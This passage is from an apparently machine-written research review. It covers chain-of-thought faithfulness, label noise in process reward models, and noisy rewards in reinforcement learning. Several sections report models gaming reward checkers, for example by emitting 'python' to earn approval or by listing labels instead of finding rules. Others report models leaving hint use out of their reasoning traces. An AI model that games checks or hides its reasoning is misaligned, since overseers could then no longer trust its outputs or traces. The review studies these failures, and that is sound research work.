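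Tian and colleagues report a more surprising result. They trained students on equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer mathematics traces, then tested them on mathematics and on general reasoning:

| Student | Mathematics, right-answer traces | Mathematics, wrong-answer traces | General, right-answer traces | General, wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
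| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

They think that wrong-answer traces are more varied and so discourage overfitting. They also propose a training method that uses both correct-answer and wrong-answer traces and gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly, which early in training are mostly wrong-answer traces. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.2% on mathematics with this method, compared with 52.7% with ordinary training on the mixture.

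But if Gemini's classification is right, most of the "wrong" mathematics traces contained no reasoning errors. For traces from MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, Gemini attributed only 23% of the failures to the reference answer or the answer checker. After training on MMLU, the advantage of wrong-answer traces was only about 2 points on mathematics, compared with 12 points on general reasoning after training on mathematics. The two datasets differ in other ways, so mislabelling may explain only part of the difference.

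Some of the general-reasoning gap may also reflect how students present their answers. Before training, Llama scored 66% on MMLU but under 1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%. The grading program probably couldn't read most of its MMLU-Pro answers. On MMLU, training on either kind of trace lowered Llama's score, to 42% with right-answer traces and 62% with wrong-answer traces.

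### Deleting leaked answers

Dropping whole traces changes which problems a student trains on. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) avoided this in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* by deleting phrases and keeping every trace. They gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher model the correct diagnosis for each of 18,388 patient cases and had it explain how the evidence led to that diagnosis. The teacher often wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter student on the original traces and another on the same traces with these statements removed.

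On 2,000 new cases, the student trained on the edited traces diagnosed 19.6% correctly, compared with 17.2% for the other student. The teacher scored 15.5% when it wasn't given the diagnosis. Problem difficulty and the number of examples were the same for both students, so they can't explain the gap, and the deletions changed trace length only slightly. However, each result comes from a single training run.

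The deleted statements were all true, so an error filter would have kept them. The harm came from the student copying a habit that made sense only for a writer who knew the answer. The student trained on the original traces wrote a "ground truth" phrase in 33.9% of the new cases and named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those. It then gave that wrong disease as its diagnosis 74.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues also improved a student by deleting a leaked answer from its training traces, and both results support the view that how a trace was written matters.

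The student may copy the diagnosis because it follows what it writes, or it may have already chosen a disease and then named it twice. Changing the disease in the "ground truth" phrase before the student gives its diagnosis would distinguish between these explanations.

### Reliance after filtering

None of these filtering studies altered a trained student's steps to see whether its answers changed. The threshold view's main practical prediction, that removing wrong steps will make a model follow its steps again, therefore still seems untested. The small effect of filtering in OpenThoughts isn't evidence against this prediction, because a student could switch from bypassing its steps to following them without becoming more accurate.

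*LIFT* (2025) comes closest to testing this, but it selects for reliance on the steps, not for their correctness. It replaces a step with a false statement and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is ln 9, about 2.2. LIFT then fine-tunes the model to make its answers depend more on its steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) increases reliance by changing the reinforcement learning method. On arithmetic problems with hints, it compares the effects of changing a hint in the question and changing it in the trace. Both papers show that training can target reliance directly, but neither shows the effect of removing wrong traces.

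A direct test would train student models on the same problems with three sets of traces: unfiltered, filtered by final answer, and filtered by careful checks of every step. The sets should be the same size and have traces of similar length. On the threshold view, the step-checked traces should produce the most reliance on written steps, if the checks bring local errors below the critical rate. The answer-checked traces might produce even less reliance than the unfiltered ones, because filtering by answer removes most of the propagating errors.

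The tester would also have to score all the questions, including those the students get wrong. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) warns that keeping only correct answers changes the sample being measured. The three students would probably get different questions right, so comparing only their correct answers could show a difference in reliance caused only by the choice of questions.

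## How much label error process supervision can bear

To filter traces by their steps, many developers train a process reward model on steps that people or programs have labelled right or wrong. Some of those labels are mistaken. A process reward model can tolerate many random mistakes, but the mistakes from automatic labelling follow a pattern, and a few of them can do more damage than many random ones.

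### Training a process reward model

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how Alibaba's Qwen team builds one. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a single number. At the end of each step, the model gives the probability r that the step is right, and training minimises

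$$L=-\sum_{t}\Big[y_t\ln r_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-r_t)\Big]$$

where y is 1 if the label for step t is "right" and 0 if it is "wrong". Suppose the model gives the false step 3 × 4 = 13 a score of 0.1. That costs 0.11 if the label is "wrong", but 2.30 if someone mistakenly labelled the step "right". Zhang and colleagues leave out every step after the first wrong one, because a step that builds on an error has no clear label.

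Developers use the finished scorer to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model during reinforcement learning. The usual test of the scorer itself is *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a set of 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step. The scorer must identify that step or classify the solution as sound. Its F1 score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a scorer that marks every solution as sound gets zero.

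The labels come from three sources. The first is human annotators, who produced the labels in PRM800K, a collection that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It is still a standard reference, although *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. The second is a large language model that judges each step. The third is Monte Carlo estimation, which needs only the final answer to each problem. Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions, made this method popular.

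### Why Monte Carlo labels err

To label a step by Monte Carlo estimation, a program cuts the solution off after that step and has a model, the completer, finish it several times. Zhang and colleagues use eight attempts. The usual rule is to label the step "right" if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer.

A completer can recover from a mistake. If it repairs a certain wrong step 30% of the time, the step has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of being labeled "right" because at least one of eight attempts succeeds. With 16 attempts, the chance rises to 99.7%. Extra attempts give a better estimate of how often the completer succeeds, but they don't show whether the step is true.

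The opposite error happens on hard problems. A completer that can finish from a correct step only 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so the step will get the label "wrong".

A stricter rule would reduce the first error but increase the second. The success rates in the top two rows here are invented, and the rest follow from them:

| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
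| Completer succeeds from a right step | 60% | 10% |
| Completer succeeds from a wrong step | 30% | 1% |
| **One success in eight is enough** | | |
| Right steps labelled "right" | 99.9% | 57.0% |
| Wrong steps labelled "right" | 94.2% | 7.7% |
| **Four successes in eight are necessary** | | |
| Right steps labelled "right" | 82.6% | 0.5% |
| Wrong steps labelled "right" | 19.4% | 0.0% |

The strict rule is far better on the easier problem but useless on the harder one. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that their scorers got worse as the number of required successes rose, even though the lenient rule accepts many wrong steps.

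A completer can recover from a false step without noticing the mistake, by bypassing the step and working from the question. The step still gets the label "right", so a completer that bypasses the steps it reads will produce worse labels than one that follows them.

### Measured error rates

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human annotations in ProcessBench. They counted a solution as noisy if the labels put its first error at the wrong step, missed the error, or marked an error in a correct solution. They found that 51.8% of solutions were noisy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are percentages of solutions, so the percentage of wrong step labels would be lower.

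Whether the labels put the first error too early or too late depended on how often the completer could solve the problem from scratch. On problems it rarely solved, the labels tended to be too early. On problems it usually solved, the stronger Qwen model's labels tended to be too late, as you would expect if the model was repairing the first mistakes it met. The Llama model's late errors were spread more evenly.

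*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K. Depending on the completer, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. The largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63.1%, so using a bigger model didn't solve the problem. But some of the disagreement must come from errors in the human labels. If 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong, even perfect labels would agree with only 80% of them.

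### What cleaner labels gain

Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on labels from all three sources. The Monte Carlo and judge labels in the middle two rows are for the same solutions:

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | Average F1 | Accuracy when picking the best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
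| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best average F1, even though they covered the fewest solutions. The Monte Carlo scorer did well on grade-school problems but badly on hard ones. On olympiad problems, it accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 97.1% for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. This is consistent with Monte Carlo labelling marking correct steps as wrong when the completer can't reach the right answer from them, although the scorers may differ for other reasons too.

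In the last column, the Qwen team's two sets of automatic labels score higher than the human ones. Picking the best of eight solutions only requires finding one with the right final answer, and Monte Carlo labels estimate whether a solution will reach it, so a scorer can be good at picking solutions but poor at finding errors. The differences are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers (66.2%) beat all four scorers.

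Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the total. A scorer trained on these did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. They applied the same filter to a larger collection to train their final 7-billion-parameter scorer, which reached an average F1 of 73.5.

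Ding and colleagues tried to clean Monte Carlo labels without a large judge. They keep problems that the completer usually solves, where its labels are more reliable. They also soften the labels of steps just before the first apparent error. If c is the completer's success rate from a step and s is its success rate on the whole problem, the label becomes

$$\hat y=\min\left(\frac{c}{s},\,1\right)$$

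Suppose two of eight attempts from a step succeed, so c is 25%. If the completer normally solves the problem 80% of the time, the step seems to have hurt its chances, and the label is 0.31. If it normally solves the problem 25% of the time, the step did no apparent harm, and the label is 1.

The cleaning reduced the share of noisy solutions from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer. Ding and colleagues measured this on ProcessBench because their own training data has no human labels. Some of the reduction comes from discarding hard problems rather than correcting labels.

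That choice seems to have affected the scorer. Trained on 197,000 solutions with cleaned labels, it averaged 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a scorer trained on PRM800K. But it was better only on the two easier sets of problems. On olympiad problems, it scored 45.9 and accepted 47.8% of sound solutions, while the PRM800K scorer scored 50.7 and accepted 87.3%. In a small sample, it caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical ones.

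Xie and colleagues instead had a language model read each successful continuation, and counted the attempt as a failure if the continuation explicitly corrected the step. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 69.3%.

The improvement is modest, perhaps because a judge has to catch nearly every repair. If a completer repairs a wrong step 30% of the time and the judge catches two-thirds of the repairs, 10% of attempts still count as successes, and the step is labeled "right" 57% of the time. Catching nine repairs out of ten would reduce that to 22%. When the completer bypasses the wrong step without comment, there is no written repair for the judge to catch.

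Training on the corrected labels nevertheless raised the scorer's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then replaced labels with the scorer's own scores wherever the two differed by more than a set amount, and trained again. After three rounds, F1 reached 57.4. In one example, a solution wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The original scorer gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final one 35.8.

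This second stage is riskier, because the scorer will overwrite correct labels when it is wrong with high confidence. The rise in F1 suggests that this stage fixed more labels than it spoiled, but the comparison with human labels covers only the first stage.

### Adding errors on purpose

Comparing label sources can't show how much label error process supervision can tolerate, because the sources differ in more than accuracy. A better test starts with good labels and adds errors at a known rate.

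Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, did this with labels for whole solutions. Their scorer learns only whether each solution contains an error and has to work out for itself which step is at fault. During training, it combines its step scores into a weighted average that leans toward the step most likely to be wrong. They took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them flawed, and replaced some of the sound ones with flawed ones that kept the label "correct":

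| Sound solutions replaced | Wrong labels in the whole set | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 64.31 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 62.43 |
| 10% | 5% | 62.42 |
| 15% | 7.5% | 62.81 |
| 20% | 10% | 61.95 |

F1 fell by about two points at the lowest label error rate and then hardly changed. The experiment found no threshold, but it tested no error rates above 10% of all labels. The small differences between the results with label errors could be chance. For comparison, one change to how training handled the weights in the average lowered F1 by 1.85 points.

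Reward models that compare whole answers can tolerate more label error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in training pairs and found no loss of performance until 30% to 40% of the pairs were wrong. The models did become less confident, with their probabilities moving toward 0.5. This is close to what the classical theory predicts for random flips below 50%.

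Monte Carlo labels can break that condition even when the overall error rate is tiny. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong and 94% of those are labeled "right", while every right step is labeled correctly. Then only 4.7% of all labels are wrong, but a scorer that learned them perfectly would approve 94% of the wrong steps, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. There is no single tolerable error rate for step labels, because errors that all fall on wrong steps can ruin a scorer at 4.7%, even though random errors can be harmless at 30%.

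In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset where this could matter. Only 3.57% of its 3.17 million steps, which come from problems with images, are labeled "wrong". The lenient rule labels a step "right" if even one of 16 attempts succeeds, but Li and colleagues argue that many steps with only a few successes are really wrong.

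They model such mistakes as random flips at rate η. If q is the true probability that a step like this one is right, the average squared size of the training update is proportional to

$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta$$

With perfect labels, the updates are largest for steps whose correctness is uncertain, the ones a scorer can learn most from. As the label error rate η rises, update size depends less on that uncertainty. At η = 0.25 the updates are equally large for every step, so their size no longer differs between informative and uninformative steps. The scorer can still learn at that error rate, because the correct label is more common than the wrong one until η reaches 0.5.

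Li and colleagues trained scorers on different quarters of the data. The quarter that produced the best scorer contained many solutions with both right and wrong steps, and its "right" labels were fairly reliable. The quarter with the lowest success rates had less reliable labels, yet it still beat a random quarter, apparently because 12.6% of its steps were labeled "wrong", compared with 3.6% in the random quarter. Having enough examples of wrong steps mattered more than the cleanest labels. By selecting for both, they matched the full dataset's performance with a tenth of the data.

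These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the lenient rule works best. Steps with few successful completions include both wrong steps that the completer corrected and right steps from which it rarely reached the correct answer. Relabelling them all as "wrong" would create new errors, but leaving out the solutions that contain them does not.

### Noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

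A scorer or answer checker can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Its mistakes then affect the model that solves the problems, and that model can learn to exploit them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for random mistakes. They consider a common method in which a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. What matters is the difference between how often right and wrong attempts earn the reward:

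$$J=P(\text{reward}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{reward}\mid\text{wrong})$$

If p is the probability of a wrong attempt, it changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\,c\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

where c is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong attempts become rarer. When J is zero, nothing systematic changes, and when it is negative, wrong attempts take over. If the checker flips every verdict with the same probability, J reaches zero at 50%.

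Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above this threshold, noise changes only how fast the model learns, not the accuracy it eventually reaches. Reaching that accuracy can still take a long time. Near the end of training, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with perfect rewards, but only 1/t if the checker sometimes rejects right answers. Halving the error with such a checker therefore takes twice as much total training, rather than about 1.4 times as much.

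Their experiments on programming problems reproduced the change of direction at J = 0, but noise also lowered the final scores within a fixed amount of training. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the model scored 20.8% with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0% when most mistakes came from rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when most came from approving incorrect ones, so checkers with the same J can do different amounts of harm.

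Other experiments in the survey disagree about how much random noise a model can take:

- Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on competition problems with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.
- Flipping the rewards for whole groups of attempts at a rate of up to 15% cost less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points.
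- El Mansouri's experiments found losses ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in training. El Mansouri used a fixed number of passes and a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but left out a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points.

Tests with Qwen models can also make bad rewards look harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each one.

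Systematic mistakes have much worse effects if the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker approved any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it yielded too little reward. The controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also led to the conclusion that neither the overall error rate nor J can reliably predict the effects of systematic errors.

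Yet some systematic errors stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that were too weak to catch every bug in a program. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but none of the three model families learned to produce more such programs. The share of undeserved rewards declined in one family and stayed flat in the other two. Correct programs still earned more reward on average, and the models apparently found no easy way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

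Process reward models seem to be easier to exploit, and a scorer that looks reliable on a fixed test can fail once another model trains against it. In one experiment from the survey, rewording a trained model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained, which means much of the gain had come from style. In another, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the reward for the whole solution.

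### Label errors and bypassing

The label error rate that a scorer can tolerate concerns how well it recognises wrong steps, while the critical step error rate in training traces concerns whether a solver uses the steps it writes. Using a scorer only to pick the best of eight solutions doesn't change the solver, so even very inaccurate labels can't make the solver start bypassing its steps.

Reinforcement learning could connect label errors to whether the solver follows its written steps. Even a perfect scorer does not directly reward the solver for following its steps, because a correct step earns the same reward whether or not the solver uses it. The scorer's mistakes begin to matter when the solver writes a wrong step.

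Suppose a solver writes a wrong step in 10% of its traces, and training pays a reward only if the final answer is right and the scorer approves every step. A solver that follows its steps gets the answer wrong whenever a step is wrong, so it earns the reward 90% of the time. A solver that bypasses them and answers 99% of questions correctly can still earn the reward after a wrong step, if the scorer misses it:

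| Wrong steps the scorer approves | Reward rate when following | Reward rate when bypassing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| 9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| 94% | 90.0% | 98.4% |

With these invented rates, bypassing the written steps earns more reward than following them once the scorer approves more than about 9% of wrong steps. This break-even point also depends on the solver, and would move if the solver made fewer mistakes or if direct calculation were harder for it. A perfect scorer would remove most of the advantage of bypassing, while rewarding only the final answer is equivalent to approving every wrong step.

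Existing scorers are probably well past that point on traces with a wrong step and a right answer, which are the ones that matter here. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on such solutions from ProcessBench. The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 3.8% of them, the one trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and the Qwen team's best, with 72 billion parameters, in 58.1%. In some of the failures, the scorer flagged the wrong step, which would still have denied the reward, so the scorers approve bad solutions less often than these figures suggest.

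The nearest experimental evidence in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker tested only whether the model's output sorted the examples correctly. After reinforcement learning, models learned to list the right label for each example instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. A stricter checker that also tested the rule on equivalent puzzles removed the advantage of listing labels. The weak checker thus led models to skip the reasoning the puzzles were meant to require. This changed what they wrote, so it isn't evidence that they bypassed their written steps.

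## Whether the thresholds carry over to harder tasks, longer training and larger models

Wang and colleagues found a critical error rate in tiny transformers that learned two-step arithmetic from scratch. The models that developers fine-tune have thousands of times as many parameters and can already solve many problems without writing out steps. Task difficulty and the way reinforcement learning rewards these models both have a large effect on whether they follow their steps. Nobody seems to have varied the step error rate in a pretrained model and then altered its steps to see whether its answers changed, so it is unknown whether either factor outweighs the error rate.

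### Harder tasks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in the written solutions of three existing models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in three or more steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets:

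| Test set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BBH | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed the planted errors more often on the harder test sets. The differences between MMLU subjects are better evidence, because the question format and the kinds of edit were the same in every subject. The rate at which Gemma followed the errors ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

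The test sets differed in both difficulty and the kind of edit, so Jia and Mu also ran the missing combinations of the two. False statements in GSM8K solutions misled Gemma 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in BBH's multistep arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. But the kind of edit mattered a great deal in some tasks. In multistep arithmetic, false statements misled Gemma 18.6% of the time, 46 percentage points less often than changed numbers.

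The automatic labels also exaggerate the trend. In a random sample of BBH solutions, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24%, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The annotators' figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to how a model will treat a wrong step. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BBH were about equally accurate, but Gemma followed the planted errors more than three times as often. This may be because GSM8K's grade-school questions include every number, so a model can redo a single step from the question even if it often fails at the whole problem. Whether a model bypasses a step depends on how hard it is to do without that step.

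Because the models could keep writing, Jia and Mu had a language model separate silent bypasses from written corrections. It classified from 4.0% to 89.2% of the surviving answers as bypasses, depending on its instructions.

The DeepSeek model resisted planted errors on all three test sets. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made the model by distillation, fine-tuning it on traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. Those traces often include checks of earlier steps, so the model may have learned from them to correct wrong steps in its written reasoning. Jia and Mu also kept only its longer solutions, so the comparison with the other two models is rough.

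### Steps a model can't do without

A model can bypass a step only if it can get the same result without writing the step. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests this with clues that are increasingly hard to use. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer. An easy clue stated the answer outright. A harder one was a line of code that set the answer to the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

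METR first measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing anything. It then examined 21,272 traces in which a model had used a clue that it could almost never work out this way. The model plausibly hid what it was doing in only three of them, by neither showing its working nor mentioning the clue. Models left this information out much more often when the clues were easy. METR says Google DeepMind reached many similar findings in a parallel study of other models.

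METR judged what the traces revealed but didn't alter any steps. Its prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. Still, if a model can't decode a clue without writing, and it writes out the decoding before giving the right answer, it very probably used what it wrote.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found similar evidence inside the models by predicting their yes-or-no answers from their internal activity just before the trace began. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.99 for all five models on questions about acceptable social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction was also the task where traces helped most, raising one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

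### How difficulty moves the critical error rate

The earlier calculation of the critical error rate allowed for r, the share of intact questions that a model gets wrong when it answers directly. On harder tasks, a model may also go wrong with a correct step in front of it. If u is the share of questions where that happens, following and bypassing do equally well when the step error rate is

$$\varepsilon_2^{*}=1-\frac{(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-r)}{1-u}$$

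If both r and u are zero, this is just the prompt error rate. Pengmei and colleagues provide some realistic values for harder tasks, because they trained one set of models to answer directly and another to write correct traces first. The last column applies the formula to their results on unfamiliar people, places and organisations, assuming that 1% of questions are corrupted:

| Task | Right answers without a trace | Right answers with a trace | Implied critical step error rate |
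|---|---|---|---|
| Name the tallest of three people | 91% | 96% | 6% |
| Sort three people by height | 18% | 92% | 81% |
| Sort four people by height | 4% | 83% | 95% |
| Chain two lookups (a person's employer, then its city) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The direct scores for sorting are about what random guessing would give. If 10% of steps were wrong, a model would do better by bypassing its steps when naming the tallest person and by following them when sorting. These thresholds are calculated, and nobody has measured them.

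However, the models that answered directly were right every time on questions about the people and places in their training problems, on all four tasks. Training loss depends on those familiar questions, where r and u were both zero, so the critical rate there would fall back to 1%. A hard task therefore discourages bypassing only if the model can't memorize its training questions. Pengmei and colleagues trained for up to 200,000 steps of 256 examples each, nearly 200 passes over their largest dataset. Developers who fine-tune a large model for many passes over a few thousand traces could run into the same problem.

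Difficulty can also stop a model from using steps it writes correctly. In another task, the model had to list everyone who met each of two conditions and then name the one person on both lists. It wrote the lists correctly 93% of the time but named the right person only 1% of the time. A critical error rate means little for such a task, because the model can't get the answer either directly from the question or from the steps.

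A larger model can do more without writing, which lowers r and should lower the critical rate on a given task. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues' five-layer model switched to bypassing sooner than their three-layer one, and Lanham and colleagues found less reliance on the written steps in the larger of two models on seven of eight tasks. But developers also give larger models harder problems, which should raise the critical rate. Jia and Mu didn't test any model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger in the largest models.

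### Longer training

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, longer training on noisy traces led models to bypass their steps. Pengmei and colleagues found that right answers after wrong traces became common early in training and then rare again. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pengmei and colleagues trained only on correct traces and never altered a step.

The measured gap between right answers and fully correct outputs can close even if a model never uses its steps, because the gap consists only of right answers that follow wrong traces. By the end of training, the model that named the tallest of three people wrote 95% of its traces correctly, so the gap could be at most 5 points, even if the model took every answer straight from the question.

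Pengmei and colleagues also disturbed the models' internal activity to see which parts the answer depended on. They found a clear chain of dependence in the two-lookup task, which models failed without a trace, but no clear pattern in the models that wrote traces for the other two tasks. The sorting result is puzzling because models also couldn't sort unfamiliar people without a trace.

The number of training steps is a poor guide to how far a model has progressed. With the smallest dataset, a model took about 86,000 steps to reach half its final accuracy at sorting three people, and about 200,000 steps for five. With 3.5 times as much data, it took 55,000 steps for three people and 118,000 for five. A researcher who compared an easy task with a hard one after 100,000 steps might therefore mistake a difference in progress for a difference in how much the model relies on its written steps.

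Researchers could test whether the two sets of results conflict by taking the models that Pengmei and colleagues trained on clean traces, training them further on noisy ones, and altering their steps at regular intervals. If Wang and colleagues are right, the models should gradually stop following their steps, sooner when naming the tallest person than when sorting.

### Reinforcement learning on final answers

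Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only a right answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and games. To measure reliance, they cut a trace off after each of its T tokens and made the model answer at once. They then averaged the difference between the answer's probability at each cut and its probability after the full trace:

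$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k,\,p_T)$$

Here p_k is the answer's probability after k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the answer was effectively fixed before the model started writing.

Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and 18 tasks ended with scores below 0.1. On the tasks where the trace ended up both unused and uninformative, training a model to answer without any trace worked about as well. This fits the idea that models bypass steps they don't need.

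The researchers then took eight tasks with scores near zero and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model, o3-mini. Without these traces, reliance ended at about 0.05. It reached 0.18 to 0.28 with 2 or 8 traces, and about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

This is some of the most direct evidence that training on traces can change how much a pretrained model relies on its written steps, but the researchers varied the number of traces, not the share that contained errors. They also left the final answers out of the fine-tuning, so the model was never trained on a wrong step followed by a right answer, the combination that should teach it to bypass its steps.

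Reinforcement learning on harder problems doesn't necessarily make a model's traces more open. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an attempt to make them more open by rewarding a version of Claude for right answers to challenging mathematics and coding problems. The researchers then put hints in multiple-choice questions and counted how often the trace mentioned a hint the model had used. Mentions at first rose by 63% on one test and 41% on another from their starting levels, but levelled off at 28% and 20% of cases.

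If a model's written steps don't mention a hint, that doesn't show that the model bypassed those steps, because nobody altered them to see whether its answer would change. The training problems were hard, but the test questions came with an answer attached, and METR found that models could read this kind of hint without writing anything. Some of the apparent hidden hint use may also have been chance. When METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same questions without hints, the model's second run got 16 of the 52 questions right that its first run had got wrong.

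How training updates the model matters as well as what it rewards. In the arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, each problem came with a professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy to about 75%, as if it had learned to copy the guess. To test this, the researchers changed the guess either in the question or where it appeared in the trace. Changing it in the question had a larger effect, and the gap grew as training went on.

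They then modified the training so that only the tokens in the trace could directly change the model's parameters. The trace then affected the answer about as much as the question did, or more. The data and rewards were the same, so any critical error rate for such models must depend on the training method as well as the data. The modification didn't always make models more robust. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on ordinary mathematics followed wrong hints about as often as before, but it mentioned them more often in its trace.

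A model that can solve a problem without a trace doesn't always bypass a wrong one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested two versions of a model on 10 problems that both could solve without a trace, giving them traces that ended in wrong answers. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave the wrong answer on all 10 problems, and the fully trained version did so on 7. Ten problems are too few to measure the difference between the versions, and both may have just copied the wrong answer from the end of the trace.

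### Rewards for using the steps

A more direct approach is to reward the model when its answer depends on its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added their reliance score to the reward and found that reliance rose with no loss of accuracy. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models can earn this kind of reward without reasoning any better.

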